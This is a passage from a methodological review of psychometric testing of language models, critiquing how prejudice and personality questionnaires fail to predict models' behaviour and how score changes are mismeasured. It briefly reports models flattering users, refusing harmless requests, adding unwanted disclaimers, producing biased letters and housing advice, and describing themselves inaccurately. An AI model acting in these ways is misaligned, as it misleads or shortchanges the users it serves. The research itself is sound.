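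To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations, then counted stereotypical words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to people who described themselves as white or black, and the score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on dilemmas about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and used GPT-4o to classify which side each piece of advice took. Its classifications matched human ones in 88 of 100 cases.

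The scales were related to one another roughly as they are in people. Across models, sexism correlated with racism at .47, respect for authority with protective, "benevolent" sexism at .43, and fairness with hostile sexism at −.37. Jung and colleagues take this as confirming the expected relationships, but with 17 models a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant at the usual 5% level. We would also expect the first and third correlations if some models had simply learned better than others which opinions are acceptable.

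The models' scores on the scales did not predict their behaviour on the tasks. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, and weak or negative for morality. Some models with the lowest sexism and racism scores showed the most bias in their letters and recommendations. Correlations may be weak because some scores depend heavily on the format. When the researchers reversed the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. But the larger Qwen models kept about 80% or more, and random error would only weaken a positive correlation, not make it negative.

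The behavioural measures also have problems. In the letters, Jung and colleagues counted words associated with warmth as stereotypically female, and their list includes "her" and "him". A letter about a woman will usually contain "her" more often than a letter about a man contains "him", because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Any model that writes normal English will therefore get a somewhat higher sexism score. This affects only one of five word lists, but it could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

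The housing task may partly measure how much information a model has about neighbourhoods. Within a model family, larger models scored lower on the racism scale but made more unequal recommendations. A larger model probably has more information about which neighbourhoods have large Black communities, and it may recommend those to a Black user even if they are poorer. A small model without this information can't make that distinction. The unequal advice could still do harm, but the negative correlation may come from model size rather than a direct connection between the scale and the behaviour.

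Only 16 models had usable results on the tasks, so a correlation would have to reach about .50 to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out a weak positive relationship like those psychologists find in people. It does show that a low score on these scales is poor evidence that a model will treat people equally.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger responses a model learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The implicit association results fit this explanation, since the models in that study also endorsed fairness and then gave stereotyped answers. Neither study tests the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving the scales and the tasks to base models and their post-trained versions, then checking whether post-training lowers the prejudice scores more than it reduces bias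 in behaviour.

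## Questionnaires and scenario tests written for language models

Nearly all the scores that failed to predict behaviour came from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A defender of self-reports can argue that words such as "talkative" and "lazy" don't describe how chatbots differ. Chatbots differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add unwanted disclaimers, and the BFI covers neither. If human trait words are the problem, models should describe themselves more accurately when asked about their own habits.

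### 300 items about chatbot habits

Juan Manuel Contreras tested this reply in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He started with habits that safety researchers had already seen vary between models, such as flattering users, hedging and refusing harmless requests. He then wrote 240 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe visible habits instead of feelings. One is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". He avoided statements that a model does something "unnecessarily", because models uniformly deny that.

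Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the statements from the first 15 runs and kept the 100 that clearly belonged to one of five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them
- Deference: keeping to the request and withholding judgement
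- Guardedness: caution, and refusing ambiguous requests
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The alphas ranged from .930 to .974. The other 15 runs produced the same five factors, with a similarity of at least .957 on an index where .95 counts as equivalence.

Both halves of that replication come from the same 25 models, whose scores hardly change between runs. It therefore shows only that these models' self-descriptions are consistent, and other models might produce different factors. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, most of the factor structure remained, but the similarity for Verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. Boldness and Verbosity also kept few reverse-keyed items, so a shared tendency to agree with items regardless of content may account for part of their high alphas.

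The models' self-reported scores differed on four of the five factors, and those differences could have matched differences in behaviour. Average Verbosity scores, for example, ranged from 1.81 for GPT-5.4 Nano to 4.35 for Gemma 3 27B. Only the Deference scores were similar across models, all of them below 2.

### Self-reports against 2,500 replies

To measure behaviour, Contreras used 20 everyday requests, four per factor, that gave a model the chance to show a habit without demanding it. One was for restaurant recommendations, which a bold model might answer with strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on all five factors. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all 2,500, except those from its own developer's models.

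The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Factor | Alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .972 | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | .974 | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .936 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
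| Boldness | .930 | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .940 | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely agreed with people's ratings (.09, 95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. In human samples, self-ratings and peer ratings correlate at about .55, although peers know a person much better than these raters knew a chatbot.

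Guardedness has an alpha of .936 but correlates at −.14 with observed behaviour. Its alpha will be high if each model describes its own caution consistently, whether or not the description is true. Internal consistency therefore can't establish validity, even for a questionnaire written for language models.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the human ratings could also explain the low correlations. People often disagreed about a single reply, and each model's score averages only about 37 ratings. Contreras estimated the reliability of these averages by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which is the highest correlation those reliabilities allow.

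For Verbosity, the two reliabilities are .994 and .31, so the highest correlation to expect is about .56. The observed correlation of .40 is 71% of that maximum. For Guardedness, the maximum is .78, and correcting for unreliability only changes the correlation from −.14 to −.18. Noisy ratings may therefore have hidden a substantial relationship for Verbosity, but they don't explain the results for the other four factors.

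The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. The confidence interval for Verbosity ran from −.18 to .70 before correction, so the corrected .71 is very rough. When Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation for Verbosity averaged .22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 requests, which gives this factor some further support. However, self-reported Verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It better predicted how often the model offered to do more (.35), so the scale seems to measure unrequested additions more than length.

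The choice of requests is a bigger weakness than the noise. Contreras considers Guardedness the most informative failure because people rated it most reliably, but only four of the 20 requests averaged in the main analysis target caution. On those four, self-reported Guardedness correlated at .35 with people's ratings (confidence interval −.05 to .62). Six to nine ratings per model are too few to show that the scale works, but a longer set of risky or ambiguous requests might give a better result.

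Guardedness also shows how easily a scoring error can change a conclusion. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for Guardedness, but Contreras had not reverse-scored some items that counted against the factor. The positive correlation disappeared when he fixed the error.

### Agreement with model judges on Responsiveness

On Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges and only .18 with people. Suppose that a single quality explains all the agreement among the three measures, and that self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings correlate with it at *a*, *b* and *c*. If none of these is negative, then

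*r*(self, judges) × *r*(people, judges) = *ac* × *bc* = *abc*² ≤ *ab* = *r*(self, people).

Self-reports and people's ratings should then correlate at .31 or more, since .53 × .59 = .31. The observed correlation is only .18, which suggests that self-reports and model judges share something that people's ratings don't reflect. The evidence is weak, though, because the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, and the difference between .53 and .18 is only just significant (*p* = .04), with no adjustment for comparing five factors.

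One plausible explanation for the agreement is that post-training gives different models a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model could use that idea when describing itself, and a judge could use it when rating replies. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement, which rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for them.

The model judges also rated 100 replies per model, many of which no person rated, while people rated an average of 12. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the correlation with people's ratings only from .18 to .26, so noise explains little of the gap. Recomputing the judges' scores from the 300 replies that both groups rated would make the comparison fairer. Until that is done, agreement between a model's self-report and a model judge is not good evidence that either is accurate. A developer who checked the Responsiveness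 scale only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

### Turning statements into situations

Instead of asking a model to describe itself, researchers can ask it what to do in a particular situation. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, expanded 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 multiple-choice scenarios. Telling models to be high or low on a Big Five trait moved their scores on this test in the right direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45% on the BFI. Lee and colleagues call this "internal validity", but, like the results from the adjective prompts in the validation study, it only shows that instructions can change the scores.

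In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with the free-form advice the models gave. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from published questionnaires. They discarded those that couldn't be turned into advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and reworded the other 155. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to try to put yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset at them.

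Google's Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios, called situational judgement tests, for each statement. In each scenario, a user describes a dilemma with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. With these scenarios, the behaviour tested matches the statement much more closely than in most earlier studies.

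In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who rated the scenario preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking. The models wrote their own replies but had to choose one action in at most two sentences. Another model then identified which action each reply recommended.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with scenario responses only for scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. A model that generally favours caution may still be right to recommend quick action in an emergency, so its response to a scenario with an obvious answer is weak evidence of its general tendency.

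A model's self-report was often a poor guide to its rank among the 25 models on the same trait. The researchers plot this but don't give correlations, so it is hard to say how poor a guide it was. They also report that every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, while most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because how often a model recommends the impulsive action depends partly on how attractive the scenario makes that action seem, and there is no reason for the midpoint of a rating scale to correspond to 50% of choices.

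The models also gave very similar advice. When people were evenly divided, answers pooled from ten models still favoured the same action at least 83% of the time. Models that differ so little are hard to rank with any test. A second comparison avoids this problem by checking whether each model more often recommends the actions that fit the statements it rates higher. The relationship was inconsistent here too, and for several traits it was negative. Small differences between models therefore don't fully explain why the self-reports failed to predict the advice.

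### The probability of everyday replies

Forcing a model to choose one action in two sentences is still unlike an ordinary conversation. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses 104 real questions, taken from chatbot conversations and advice forums, with five possible replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people completed short questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The researchers labelled a reply as agreeable if people who scored high on agreeableness tended to identify with it.

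The researchers then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce the labelled replies. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gave each model a score for each trait, from which they ranked the traits within that model. They compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers:

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
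| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 | .26 |

The values are goals such as security, achievement and power, measured with a separate 40-item questionnaire. The Big Five scores come from the BFI-44. The .31 and .26 are average rank correlations within a model. They measure how well the two methods agree on whether a model is, for example, more agreeable than it is open, not how well a questionnaire ranks one model against another.

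The result for any one model is very uncertain because there are only five traits to rank. The Big Five correlations ranged from −.50 to .90. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average over eight independent models would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about .18, so the average of .26 is compatible with no agreement. The difference between .26 and .77, however, was statistically significant.

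A trait can rank low on the probability scores because the replies that express it are long, since each added word lowers a reply's probability. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. But they did not score each labelled reply relative to the other replies to the same question, so a trait can also rank low because its questions have less predictable answers. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the new measure rather than the questionnaires.

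The study also suggests why questionnaire answers look so consistent. Models could usually tell which trait a BFI item measures, but they could hardly ever do this for the everyday replies. The researchers reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". An item's trait explained 49% of the variation among a model's BFI answers before the rewording and 24% afterwards, and the drop occurred in all eight models.

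This suggests that models answer consistently partly because they recognize which items go together. But the rewritten items are also narrower and sometimes less flattering, so people might answer them less consistently too. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

### The Core Sentiment Inventory

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, claim that a test without self-description predicts much better. Their Core Sentiment Inventory contains 5,000 common nouns and verbs in English and 5,000 in Chinese. A model sees 30 words at a time and says whether it associates each more with "comedy" or "tragedy". It does this twice, with the words in a different order. Its optimism score is the share of words it labels "comedy" both times, and its pessimism score is the share it labels "tragedy" both times. In English, GPT-4o scored .48 for optimism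 and .27 for pessimism.

Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o repeated its answer on 75% of the English words and 52% of the BFI items. These figures aren't comparable, because random answers would match half the time on the words, which have two options, and a fifth of the time on the BFI items, which have five.

Their main claim is that the scores correlate at more than .85 with the sentiment of the models' own writing. To test this, they had each model write 600 short stories, using five seed words from the inventory for each story. Zero to five of those words were ones the model had labelled "tragedy". Another model, Qwen2-72B, rated how negative each story was, and stories with more "tragedy" seeds were rated more negative.

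Ma and colleagues used the model's test answers to choose what went into the story prompts, so this criterion is not independent of the test. The model's pessimism score is also the same for all 600 stories, so the correlation cannot be with that score. The correlation shows that a model writes darker stories when prompted with words it associates with tragedy, but the words themselves could explain this. The researchers tried to avoid emotional words by leaving out adjectives and adverbs, but the inventory still includes "bullying" and "party". Almost any writer would produce a darker story from "bullying" than from "party".

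As a simple control, researchers could choose one model's seed words using another model's labels. If the correlation stayed just as high, the labels would reflect ordinary word meanings that the models share. To test the pessimism score itself, researchers could give every model the same seeds and check whether the models with higher scores write darker stories. This test would need many more models than the six in the study.

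## What subtracting one score from another removes

Some researchers accept most of these criticisms but reply that they don't need a correct score, because the change between two personality scores can be right even if both scores are wrong. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will still correctly show a loss of three kilos.

Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) make this defence explicitly in *Chameleon LLMs*. They had a chatbot take a 50-item Big Five questionnaire before and after a 20-turn conversation with a simulated user. They don't claim that models have intrinsic personalities, and they concede that there is no legitimate way to check the accuracy of a self-assessment. But they write that self-assessments "can still reveal relative changes that follow structured and predictable patterns".

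Subtracting one score from another removes any error that is the same in both, even if nobody knows its source or size. For example, a model may always reject items about parties, or always sound agreeable because of its post-training. Neither tendency affects the difference if it changes both scores by the same amount.

Subtracting one score from another removes an error only if the error is the same in both, and *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) gives some evidence that it can be. The study compared models' ratings of themselves with ratings by other models acting as observers. The two differed most on agreeableness, and the pattern of differences was similar across models. It hardly changed when the researchers reversed the response scale or presented all 50 items at once. But a study of personality change alters the character the model plays or the conversation before the test, which could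 affect the error in ways that these format changes don't.

### Subtraction in the response model

Meyer and colleagues' response model shows when the argument holds. They tested language models only in their default state, so the derivation below applies the response model to a question they didn't study.

As before, *θ* is the trait level and *b* the response bias. If *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items, the trait score is on average

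*S* = *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*.

Subtracting the score before from the score after, and writing Δ for each change, gives

Δ*S* = Δ*θ* + (1 − 2*p*)Δ*b*.

The last term disappears if the bias is the same in both conditions, because Δ*b* is then zero. If the bias changes, the term disappears only when half the items are reverse-keyed.

Suppose a model's trait level stays at 3.4 while its bias rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its scores would depend on the scale:

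| Scale | Share of reverse-keyed items | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 0% | 3.90 | 4.30 | +0.40 |
| Keyed like BFI openness | 20% | 3.70 | 3.94 | +0.24 |
| Keyed like BFI extraversion | 37.5% | 3.53 | 3.63 | +0.10 |
| Keyed like IPIP-NEO-300 neuroticism | 45% | 3.45 | 3.49 | +0.04 |
| Balanced | 50% | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 |

The whole rise of 0.40 on the first scale is false. A scale with only reverse-keyed items would show an equally false fall.

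Researchers can check for this if they keep the answers to individual items. In the example, the model's average raw answer to forward-keyed items rises from 3.9 to 4.3, and its average raw answer to reverse-keyed items rises from 3.1 to 3.5. A real increase in the trait would have raised the first average and lowered the second. With *F* and *R* for the two raw averages, the estimates are

estimated Δ*θ* = (Δ*F* − Δ*R*)/2

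estimated Δ*b* = (Δ*F* + Δ*R*)/2.

This works on an unbalanced scale too, though a scale with only two reverse-keyed items will give a noisy estimate.

### Bias that changes with the condition

Xing and colleagues tested the chatbot first with no conversation in its context, then with the whole dialogue. An enthusiastic user might make it more likely to agree with any statement, including statements about itself.

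Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with the response scale reversed to check whether their results depended on the format. The raw scores moved slightly, but the correlations between the user's personality and the chatbot's changes kept the same pattern, so a habit of picking the first or last option is unlikely to explain the changes. The check provides little evidence about a habit of agreeing, because a model can agree just as easily when "agree" comes first. Meyer and colleagues also found that reversing the scale for every item did not separate bias from trait.

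Correlating the score changes with users' personalities also gives some protection against a bias toward agreeing with statements. If every conversation increased the chatbot's agreement with all statements by the same amount, the resulting score changes would not correlate with the user's personality. The bias could produce a correlation only if it rose more with some users than with others. It would also affect the traits unequally, because the published key for this questionnaire reverses eight of the ten emotional stability items and five of the ten extraversion items. If the chatbot's rating of every item rose by 0.4 points, its emotional stability score would fall by 2.4 points on the study's scale of 10 to 50, and its extraversion score would not change.

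Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, may have found a change in bias without looking for one. They gave the BFI to models playing 100 characters, before and after each character went through a life event such as a promotion or a divorce. After each of the 11 events, the typical model's openness scores fell for more characters than they rose for. Openness is the BFI's least balanced scale, so a slightly weaker tendency to agree would lower it more than any other trait. That can't fully explain the results, because conscientiousness rose more often than it fell after every event, and a weaker tendency to agree would have lowered it a little. The researchers have released their logs, so anyone could compare the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

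Balanced items don't correct for socially desirable answering, because the response model includes it in *θ*. The number of questions per prompt can change how desirable the answers are, so it has to be the same in both conditions. Even then, a long conversation, or one that mentions psychology, might have a similar effect. A researcher should suspect socially desirable answering when neuroticism falls and the other four traits all rise.

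### Floors, ceilings and starting points

On an agreeableness scale with a maximum of 5, a model that starts at 4.6 can gain at most 0.4 points, while one that starts at 3.6 can gain 1.4. If the same instruction raises the first by 0.4 and the second by 1.0, we can't conclude that the second is easier to influence.

The range of scores a model can get may be narrower than the full scale. In *LMLPA* (2024), which assesses personality from a model's language, models prompted to have extreme personalities rarely reached the ends of the scale. The paper suggests that safeguards against extreme personalities are responsible, but a scoring method that rarely gives a 1 or a 5 would produce the same result.

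Ceilings also stop a balanced scale from cancelling a change in bias. Suppose *θ* stays at 4.6 while *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The average on forward-keyed items would rise from 4.8 to 5.4, but the scale ends at 5. The rescored average on reverse-keyed items falls the full distance, from 4.4 to 3.8. The balanced score therefore drops from 4.6 to 4.4, although the trait hasn't changed. This matters for language models because many start with high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

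A different problem arises when researchers use the first score to predict the change. Xing and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted the chatbot's changes from 31 features, and these explained between 25% of the variance (extraversion) and 64% (emotional stability). The chatbot's initial scores were the most influential features. But the initial score is part of the change, since the change is the second score minus the first. If the first score is high by chance, the change will tend to be negative. Even if the two scores were completely unrelated and equally variable, their covariances would give

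correlation of first score and change = −1/√2 ≈ −.71,

and the first score would "explain" half the variance in the change. Some of the predictability that Xing and colleagues report is therefore arithmetic. To measure the user's influence, we would want to know how much the user's features add to a regression that already includes the chatbot's first score.

### Items that change meaning

Psychologists encountered these problems long before language models. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager, who studied programmes for improving organisations, argued that a person's questionnaire answers can change in three ways. In alpha change, the person has changed and uses the scale as before. In beta change, the person has recalibrated the scale, so that a 4 no longer stands for the same amount. In gamma change, the person has come to understand the quality being measured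 differently.

A manager might rate herself 4 out of 5 as a listener, take a course, learn how often she interrupts people, and then rate herself 3. She may well have become a better listener. If so, subtracting 4 from 3 gives a change in the wrong direction, because her standard has risen. Researchers in education and health call this response shift. In the late 1970s, George Howard and colleagues tested one remedy, which is to ask people after the course to rate how they were before it, so that they apply the new standard to both ratings.

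Persona prompts could easily cause both problems in a language model. A model playing a monk in a silent order might rate itself as quite talkative because it is comparing itself with other monks, which would be beta change. Gamma change seems most likely when a researcher compares a default assistant with an assigned character. "Tends to be lazy" might refer to short or careless replies when the assistant answers, and to staying in bed when the character answers. The response model can't represent this, because it assumes that an item relates to the trait in the same way in both conditions. Comparing two human characters is safer than comparing either with the default assistant.

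A retrospective rating makes less sense for a model, which has no memory of the earlier test unless the researcher includes that test in the context. Researchers could instead use anchoring vignettes, another survey method. In each condition, the model reads the same short description of a stranger and rates how talkative that person is. If the rating rises from 3 to 4, the model is using the scale differently. This detects recalibration fairly directly, though it may miss changes that affect only items about the model itself.

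Even without a change in meaning, a score may change by more or less than the trait does. If a model's score rises by only half a point for each point of the trait, subtracting one score from another removes any constant error, but the difference is still only half the true change. Its direction will be right, but its size will not be comparable with that of another model whose scores scale differently with the trait.

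### Echoes of the manipulation

A model can also answer a questionnaire by repeating the trait words in its prompt, which was also a problem with the adjective prompts in the validation study. Subtraction removes none of this effect, because only one of the two conditions includes the prompt.

*MindShift* (2025) shows how easily researchers can mistake such an effect for validity. The study gave models the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and added biases to the prompts. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time for strong positive biases and 95% to 97% of the time for negative ones. The paper counts this as evidence that the scales measure the intended traits, but a model that only matched each item to the prompt would do just as well. The study also used the MMPI's built-in check for inconsistent answers, which can't detect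 this matching because a model that follows the prompt closely will answer similar items in similar ways.

Balanced keying doesn't detect it either, because a model that follows the prompt will agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones, as a respondent with a higher *θ* would.

The risk varies with the design. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after giving them a situation such as being in a bar or having lost a job. They presented the items one at a time and randomized the order of the answer options, both good precautions. But they also told the model in each prompt to take the situation into account, so more anxious answers after a job loss may show only that the model followed the instruction. Xing and colleagues never gave the chatbot the description of the user's personality, so it could not repeat that description,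 though it could still carry over the user's tone.

A simple check is to sort the items by whether they share words with the prompt. If the score for "is talkative" rises after a prompt containing "talkative" but the score for "generates a lot of enthusiasm" does not, the model is probably repeating words. If both scores rise, the result is less informative, because a capable model can connect talkativeness with enthusiasm even when the prompt and the item share no words.

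### When unreliable differences matter

Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby warned in 1970 that differences between scores are often much less reliable than the scores themselves, and advised researchers to avoid using them where they could. If two scores have equal variances and the same reliability *r*, and correlate with each other at *c*, then

reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

If two tests each have a reliability of .90 and their scores correlate at .80, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only .50. Subtraction removes most of the differences between respondents, which are largely the same on both tests, but keeps the random errors of both.

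Unreliable difference scores make it harder to compare how much different models change. Suppose researchers rank 20 models by how far a hostile user lowers their agreeableness, and the differences have a reliability of .50. Half the variance in those differences is noise. A correlation between the models' changes and something else, such as their size, would be at most about 71% of its true value, even if the other quantity were measured without error.

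Low reliability matters much less for an average shift. If a prompt raises extraversion by exactly 0.5 points in all 20 models, the reliability of the differences is zero because the models don't truly differ in how much they change, yet the estimate of the average rise may be very precise. David Rogosa and John Willett made the related point in 1983 that differences can be quite reliable when respondents really do change by different amounts. Low reliability is therefore no reason to dismiss every study of change. Researchers can also give the same language model a hundred versions of a questionnaire, an option Cronbach and Furby's readers lacked because human respondents would get bored.

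Psychologists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a single respondent has changed. It divides the change in score by the standard error expected from measurement noise alone. If nothing has changed, values beyond ±1.96 should occur about 5% of the time. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) used the index in a randomised trial with 968 people, who practised supporting a simulated person in distress while a language model scored their messages. Among those who got no feedback, 4.5% passed the threshold in either direction, close to the 5% expected from noise. Among those who got personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than the threshold.

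The same calculation works for a model. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across equivalent wordings, and a researcher uses one wording before a change and another after it, the difference has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.3, or about 0.83 points. Few manipulations weaker than an explicit persona prompt are likely to produce a difference that large, so researchers need a more precise design.

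### A design that checks the assumptions

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new system prompt makes its chatbot less agreeable. The questionnaire should have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, none of which share words with the new prompt. The company should also report scores for the two sets separately, so readers can see whether the bias changed.

The company should then write perhaps ten equivalent wordings of the questionnaire and use all of them with both the old and the new system prompt. Subtracting within each wording removes most of the effect of wording. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across wordings, and wordings that give high scores with one system prompt also tend to do so with the other (a correlation of .9). The differences then have a standard deviation of only 0.18, and an average fall of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of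 about 0.17 to 0.43. If the company used a separate set of ten wordings for each system prompt, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.68, and it couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

Next comes an irrelevant control. Any new system prompt may change the scores a little, even one that only rearranges the instructions. The company should therefore write several harmless revisions of the old prompt, with about the same length as the new one, and subtract their average effect:

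effect = change with the new prompt − average change with the harmless revisions.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used a control of this kind. They gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and from no persona. The answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, in every model and on every dataset. Without the paraphrases, they could not have estimated how much of the variation came from the personas themselves.

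Wang and colleagues come closest to the full design. They repeated the BFI in eight models with no event in between, and trait scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model. After an event and a written reflection on it, scores moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points. For each model, they calculated an interval for the difference between the two averages by resampling whole characters instead of single answers, since answers from the same character aren't independent. All eight intervals were above zero. When they reworded the events, the average change kept the same direction in 80% to 93% of the 55 combinations of event and trait.

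The study did not test an irrelevant event, such as repainting a fence. Its repeated test measures how much scores change when nothing happens, but not how much they would change after any event, relevant or not. This matters because, in the main experiment, traits that were not expected to change did so about as often as traits that psychologists expect to change. A general reaction to being told a story and asked to reflect on it would explain this.

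The last requirement is an outside criterion, a measure of the change that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. One option is to read the model's internal activations. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* did this for 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B and detected shifts towards the user's style without asking the model about itself. This avoids response bias, but a shift in activations still has to be linked to what the model does. The company could instead collect the chatbot's replies to ordinary customers under both system prompts and have people rate them without knowing which prompt produced which reply.

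Wang and colleagues had the models make ten decisions in concrete scenarios before and after each event. The correlations between changes in the BFI scores and changes in the decisions ranged from .003 to .105, and the interval was clearly above zero in only three of the eight models. Noise must have weakened the correlations, since both measures are differences and ten decisions are few, but it would have to be severe to hide a strong relationship. If the two sets of differences had reliabilities of only .50 and .30, a perfect relationship would still produce a correlation of about .39.

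## Score changes after prompts, chats and fine-tuning

Few published studies of score changes meet all these requirements. Most have a baseline, but many change several things at once between the two tests, so their results have more than one possible explanation.

### Situations and life events

Yu and colleagues tested four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that surround a model with extra instructions and steps. Before and after each situation, they used the NEO-FFI, a questionnaire with 12 items for each Big Five trait and trait scores from 12 to 60. The situations came from six places, including a bar and a workplace, and six life events, including marriage, divorce and unemployment.

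The second prompt told the model to take its situation into account and listed the model's scores and some of its answers from the first test. No model retook the test with these additions but without a new situation, so the effect of the situation can't be separated from the effect of the additions.

Yu and colleagues define two measures of change. The change coefficient *B* comes from the regression

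*Y* = *α* + *BC* + *ε*,

where *Y* is the trait score and *C* is 1 in the situation and 0 at baseline. With this single predictor, *B* is just the average score in the situation minus the average score at baseline. The standardised mean change divides the same difference by the spread of the scores:

*d* = (mean after − mean before) / pooled standard deviation.

After a simulated divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points (a standardised change of −1.68) and its neuroticism rose by 11.6 (2.27), almost a full point per item on the five-point answer scale. The standardised change averaged over the five traits, ignoring direction, was 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and about 6.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.05 in studies of people after divorce.

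Yu and colleagues conclude that models react much more strongly than people do. But their comparison has the same flaw as Huang and colleagues' use of human norms. The human standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people, while the model's reflects only variation between its own test runs. Gemini's standardised change in extraversion after divorce was −18.5. Since the scale spans only 48 points, the standard deviation must have been below 2.6 points, so much of this figure is due to how little Gemini's baseline scores varied. The human studies also followed people through real events over time, whereas the models answered immediately and in character.

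The models don't reliably match the direction of human change either, although Yu and colleagues say they do. In the human studies they cite, neuroticism fell slightly after all six life events. GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose after all six, with clear increases after divorce and unemployment. The model may be reproducing the common belief that losing a job makes people anxious.

Some of the published figures are unusable. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, the standardised changes equal the human changes multiplied by a constant for each trait (about 1.3 for Claude's openness), a pattern that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. The standardised changes also show Claude's neuroticism falling slightly after divorce, while the text reports a rise of more than 14 points. The effects of places are doubtful for all four models, because every coefficient in the detailed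 results is smaller than its standard error.

A further experiment with GPT-4o-mini provides a rough version of the missing control. Yu and colleagues gave it characters with high, medium or low levels of each trait before the first test. The conscientiousness of highly conscientious characters then changed as follows:

| Second test | Change in conscientiousness |
|---|---|
| Six places | −1.59 to −1.76 |
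| Childbirth | −1.38 |
| New relationship | −1.24 |
| Marriage | −1.27 |
| Graduation | −1.22 |
| Divorce | −2.85 |

Whether the character was in a bar or at work made almost no difference. The fall of about 1.3 points after four quite different happy events probably comes from something all the second tests share, such as the new instructions. Subtracting that fall leaves about 1.6 points for divorce, a little over half the reported change.

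Yu and colleagues also conclude that high trait levels restrain change and low levels amplify it. After divorce, neuroticism rose by 6.2 points from 13.5 in characters set to be low on it, and fell by 2.7 points from 55.1 in those set to be high. But the scale runs from 12 to 60, so both groups started near an end and mostly had room to move towards the middle.

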